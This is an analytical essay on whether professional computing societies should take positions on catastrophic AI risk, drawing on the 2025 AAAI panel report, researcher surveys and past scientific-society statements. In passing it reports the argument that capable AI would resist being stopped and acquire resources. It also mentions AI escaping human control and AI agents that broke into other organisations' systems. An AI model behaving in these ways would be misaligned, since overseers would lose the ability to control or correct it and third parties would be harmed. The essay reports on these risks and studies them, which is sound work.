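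The resulting report, AAAI (2025), has 17 chapters. Eight are mainly about AI systems and methods: reasoning, factuality and trustworthiness, agents, evaluation, AI with a physical body, cognitive science, hardware, and the diversity of research approaches. The other nine cover ethics and safety, social good, sustainability, scientific discovery, AGI, perceptions of AI versus reality, research outside the AI community, the role of academia, and geopolitics.

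A notice in the report describes the findings as the panellists' own opinions, not those of "their institutions or companies". The notice does not mention AAAI, which leaves some doubt about whose views the findings are, because AAAI's president chose the panellists, its staff ran the survey and its name is in the report's title.

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. They set out the argument for catastrophic risk in some detail. According to this argument, people find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so highly capable AI systems would very likely pursue goals that conflict with ours. Almost any goal would also give a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, which would make it harder to stop.

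Conitzer and Russell also explain why academic AI researchers long avoided such questions. The field had suffered several "winters" after promising too much, so researchers learned not to speculate about the future. They reject the idea that ethics deals with present harms and safety with future ones. They point out that a self-driving car can be unsafe today, and that it would be morally wrong to build an AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. They mention the suspicion that companies emphasise extreme outcomes to distract people from existing harms, but question whether companies benefit from the claim that their products could end humanity.

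Many of their research challenges are open questions, such as what the early signs of AI escaping human control might be. But they also firmly conclude that the ethical and safety risks are more urgent than before, and write that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms to address them".

This panel sounded far more worried than the 2009 panel, even though seven people sat on both. AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime. Rossi's choice of panellists probably mattered too, because Russell is one of the best-known researchers to warn about losing control of AI. A president who appoints a panel can considerably influence what outsiders think the society believes.

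### What the survey can support

Rossi's panel also surveyed the AAAI community and got 475 responses. About 20% of the respondents were students, and 53% were from North America. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and corporate research for 19%.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% (roughly 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 147) answered those on AI with a physical body. Nearly all the published percentages for ethics and safety are consistent with 160 people having answered.

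Of the respondents who answered the questions about safety, 60.62% chose regulation as a key strategy for AI safety. That is 97 people, about a fifth of everyone who took the survey. Technical research (71.88%) and education (74.38%) had more support. The result can't be generalized to AAAI's membership, because people who choose to answer questions about safety may well be more worried about it than others. They also may not have had catastrophe in mind, since their most common ethical concern was misinformation, at 75%.

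Both sides can cite the answers on AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place. But 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed, a much more drastic intervention than most AI regulation. In a forum post, van der Weij adds that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

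These figures need the same caution as the one on regulation. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, although people could skip topics. Even if everyone had answered, the 70% who opposed a halt would be about 333 people, and many times that number attend NeurIPS.

Advocates can use a survey like this even when the society that ran it stays neutral. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), part of a report critical of the AI industry, cites the 76% figure to counter claims that AGI could be two years away. AAAI's name lends that argument some authority without AAAI having to endorse it.

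The forecast about scaling reflects what respondents believed in 2024–25. AI systems have become much more capable since then, especially in mathematics and software engineering. Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, have argued in a Comment for Nature that general intelligence has already arrived, as Johnson reports, though others use a more demanding definition of AGI. The newer systems do not show whether scaling alone would have been enough, because developers also changed their training methods. But if AAAI had adopted the majority's forecast as an institutional position, it might already have had to revise that position.

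AAAI's panellists could return to the subject without retracting anything. Members of the panel discussed AGI on video in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), and AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) presents a further discussion of the perception and reality of AI. Rossi has also given her own view, saying in IBM's *Beyond big models* that people mean different things by AGI and that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it.

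### The AI, Ethics, and Society conference

AAAI and ACM also host debate through the jointly sponsored AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, first held in 2018. Conitzer and Russell trace it and FAccT to a community concerned mainly with immediate harms. That community found somewhat more support among academic AI researchers than people who speculated about the long-term future did. The conference publishes work on many of AI's effects. Conitzer and Russell do not say how many of its papers concern catastrophic risk, but its origins suggest that the share is small.

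A conference can be open to every view and still attract mostly one kind of work, because researchers tend to submit papers where they expect reviewers to be interested. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring ethics and safety researchers together. Its first conference, in February 2025, had 700 attendees and many more online. AAAI publishes papers from that association's conference too, including a proposal for an international agreement to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

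## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence

### Can a society speak for divided members?

Supporters of neutrality argue that a society would mislead the public by announcing one view of catastrophic risk when its members hold many. Their opponents reply that a society can take a position if a clear majority of its members support it, or if they broadly agree on a narrower point. Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how much they agree.

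The best-known figures come from a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, including AAAI's conference, and 2,778 replied, or roughly 15%. In one question, the team asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also reported that 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

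AI has advanced a lot since 2023, but people still use the answers respondents gave that year as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of the 2023 respondents.

In a larger survey, by contrast, only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), and 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. The researchers, at University College London, invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Their reported response rate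 of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

These results are compatible with Grace's. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about propaganda, which is already a problem. The 3% figure also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and instructions) separately, at 4%. Advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment made up another 4.6%. Together with existential risk, these categories come to at most 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one.

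The two teams disagree about method. O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could predict the future, and hides their uncertainty. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who sat on both AAAI panels, refused to take the 2023 survey for a similar reason. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat.

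In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that the team paid people to respond, so the survey should not have attracted mainly worried researchers. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, which is fairly good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result. Grace also criticises the London team's 4% response rate, although her own was only about 15%. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

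A vote of all members might understate the worries of people who study AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who are already worried are probably more likely to study the subject, so their greater concern does not show that they are right.

Polling people who attend a debate would be worse. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean probability of extinction or disempowerment of 50.5%, about three times the mean in Grace's survey. They had chosen to come, and were asked a slightly different question, about "unimpeded" AI development.

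Opinion on the pace of AI may have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Most respondents to AAAI's earlier survey opposed a halt to research. The results don't strictly conflict, because slowing is milder than halting, and a researcher might want to slow the largest companies while continuing ordinary research.

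A society could accurately tell the public that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but not that most of them expect it or that it is their main worry. The evidence would better support a statement on accountability, since two thirds of the London team's respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. None of these surveys covers the membership of ACM, IEEE or BCS, so a society that wanted to speak for its members would still have to ask them.

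### Does taking a position cost trust?

Supporters of neutrality also fear that a society would lose the trust that makes its opinion valuable. The best evidence for this concerns a journal, Nature, which endorsed Joe Biden for president of the United States in October 2020. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang tested the effects in an online experiment with 4,260 participants, published in 2023. He registered his plan in advance and told a randomly chosen group about the endorsement.

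Trump supporters who learned of Nature's endorsement of Biden trusted the journal much less. They rated it as less well informed about science and more biased, and they asked for fewer Nature articles on how well vaccines worked when Zhang offered them. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and the endorsement did little to change opinions of the candidates. Zhang concluded in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* that the endorsement had reduced and polarised trust in both Nature and scientists.

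Nature's political endorsement reduced trust in Nature much more than trust in scientists in general. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin emphasise this difference when they summarise Zhang's results in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. If the same held in computing, a society that took an unpopular position would harm itself much more than its field.

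*When scientific journals take sides during an election*, in The Conversation, reports a similar result from another experiment on the 2020 endorsements. Trust in science fell, especially among conservatives, and people's stated willingness to follow health advice such as wearing masks fell with it.

There is also evidence that scientists can advocate without losing trust. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published an experiment in which 1,235 Americans read a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. Some of the six versions only reported a finding, while others urged action. Readers found the scientist less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he called for limits on carbon emissions from power plants. The particular policy seems to have mattered more than whether he recommended one.

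A statement on AI risk is quite different from endorsing a candidate, which the law prohibits AAAI, ACM and IEEE from doing. Nature asked readers to reject a politician whom many of them supported, and its expertise in science did not obviously extend to choosing presidents, whereas a computing society would be speaking about its own subject.

Polls suggest that a society's call for an AI slowdown would be popular. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) cites five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in the polls that compared them, and the Trump administration had rejected calls for a slowdown. A society that endorsed one might look partisan to some of the president's supporters, even if it never mentioned him.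 A statement that AI systems need independent testing would probably carry less of this risk.

The experiments also measured only the general public's reactions. A society depends on members who pay dues and review papers for free, and they could object to a position that the public liked. Staying neutral may also reduce trust, particularly if people later learn that a society knew of a serious danger and did not mention it.

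### Do statements by societies change anything?

If statements rarely influence governments, even a small loss of trust might outweigh the benefit of making them. Two American precedents show what societies can do and how hard it is to measure the result.

After President Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, the American Physical Society (APS), the main US society for physicists, appointed a group to study directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the group, and the government gave it classified information. A separate committee of senior physicists reviewed the report, and officials checked it for secrets before APS released it in 1987.

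The group did not say whether the United States should build a shield. It found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. The physicists estimated that, even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether such weapons would work and survive an attack.

APS's elected Council then took its own policy position, advising against an early commitment to deploying parts of the shield. Because the study and the policy position were separate, readers could accept the technical findings and reject the Council's advice, and the study group did not have to agree about nuclear strategy.

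The office in charge of missile defence thought the report too pessimistic. But the government never deployed directed-energy weapons in space, and by the early 1990s it had shifted its focus to interceptors that would collide with missiles. The physicists' technical judgement has held up well. Their influence is harder to establish, since Congress was already cutting the programme's budget requests and the Cold War was about to end.

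The second precedent is a letter on climate change that the leaders of 18 US scientific organisations sent to every senator in October 2009, while the Senate was considering climate legislation. The signatories included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the American Chemical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. The leaders wrote that the climate was changing, that greenhouse gases from human activities were the main cause, and that avoiding the worst effects would require dramatic cuts in emissions. They did not endorse a particular bill.

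The signatories signed as leaders of their organisations, so the letter was somewhere between a personal appeal and an institutional position. AAAI's leaders were more careful in 2023 and added a disclaimer.

The climate letter did not persuade the Senate to limit emissions. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to do so in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on their own version in July 2010. The letter may still have helped senators answer colleagues who claimed that scientists were divided, but a strong scientific consensus, stated jointly by many societies, was not enough to overcome political opposition.

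A computing society would find the climate letter harder to imitate than the APS study. By 2009, climate scientists had decades of measurements and repeated international assessments, and AI researchers have nothing comparable on the risk of extinction. The APS physicists needed much less agreement because they examined the performance of particular machines. Computing researchers could test particular methods, such as ways to detect deception by an AI system.

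They would need access like the physicists had. The leading AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and a society that relied on published papers could miss the most worrying results. Some companies have started to give outsiders access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). A society could ask for the same terms if it kept control over what it published.

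Slowness is a bigger obstacle. APS took more than three years to produce its study, and a report on AI that took as long would describe systems that developers had already replaced. A standing group that published short findings every few months would be more useful, though it would have less time to review each one.

### Is silence itself a position?

Some people argue that a scholarly body can't avoid taking sides by saying nothing. Nature's editors made this argument in March 2023 in response to Zhang's experiment. They accepted that endorsements could have drawbacks but thought that inaction had drawbacks too, and they defended their decision to endorse.

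Silence from computing societies could reassure people who ought to be worried. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that people have often assumed nobody working in AI fears an existential catastrophe, which would be a good reason to relax if it were true. A society that knows it is false and says nothing leaves the mistake uncorrected, and AAAI's 2009 panel went further and recommended reassuring the public. But a society could correct the mistake by publishing a survey of its members instead of taking a position.

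Outsiders also interpret a society's silence in light of what else it talks about. If a society never comments on public questions, its silence on extinction risk reveals nothing. ACM has published detailed views on audits, privacy and the environmental effects of AI, so readers might conclude that it considers extinction risk unimportant, even if the real reason for its silence is that its members disagree. A society could prevent this misunderstanding by explaining why it hasn't taken a position.

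Companies and their employees were prominent in the 2026 debate on slowing frontier AI. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not a pause. In September, after AI agents run by several companies had broken into other organisations' systems, Amodei published a plan for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported pacing development, while some other technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

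Other organisations had taken a collective position earlier that year. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its web page displays the logos of 42 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and Pause AI. Judging by their names, none is a scholarly society. This is weak evidence about what the societies think, because they may not have been invited, or may have agreed with the aim but disliked the text. Unions and campaign groups can also sign such a declaration more easily, because they exist to press for their members' interests or beliefs.

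Another campaign would give scientific bodies a role even if they did not sign. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence would keep the ban in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names only individuals as signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. If a government adopted this test, somebody would have to decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, and a professional society would be an obvious choice. Its survey of members could then help decide whether the ban continued, so hosting the debate would have nearly as much political effect as joining it.

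Vardi's remarks about funding suggest that employers and sponsors might influence whether a society takes a public position. Some of the AAAI leaders who signed the 2023 letter also worked for large technology firms. None of this shows that a company blocked or changed a society's statement, but members have reason to ask who funds their society and what the money pays for.

It is also unclear how company influence would change a society's position. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But researchers at frontier companies may expect more dramatic change than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of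 AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These estimates count against the idea that companies silence all their worried staff. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives also support slowing down, and employees elsewhere may find it harder to disagree with their managers.

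For comparison, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks because they saw solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

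The medallists signed as individuals, so they needed no society's approval and committed no other mathematician to their view. They were also well qualified to speak, since few people know more about what mathematical research is for. Equally distinguished computer scientists who warned about extinction would be speaking partly outside their field. They also wouldn't have to consult younger researchers, whose careers AI may affect most. A society could poll its members to find out what they thought.
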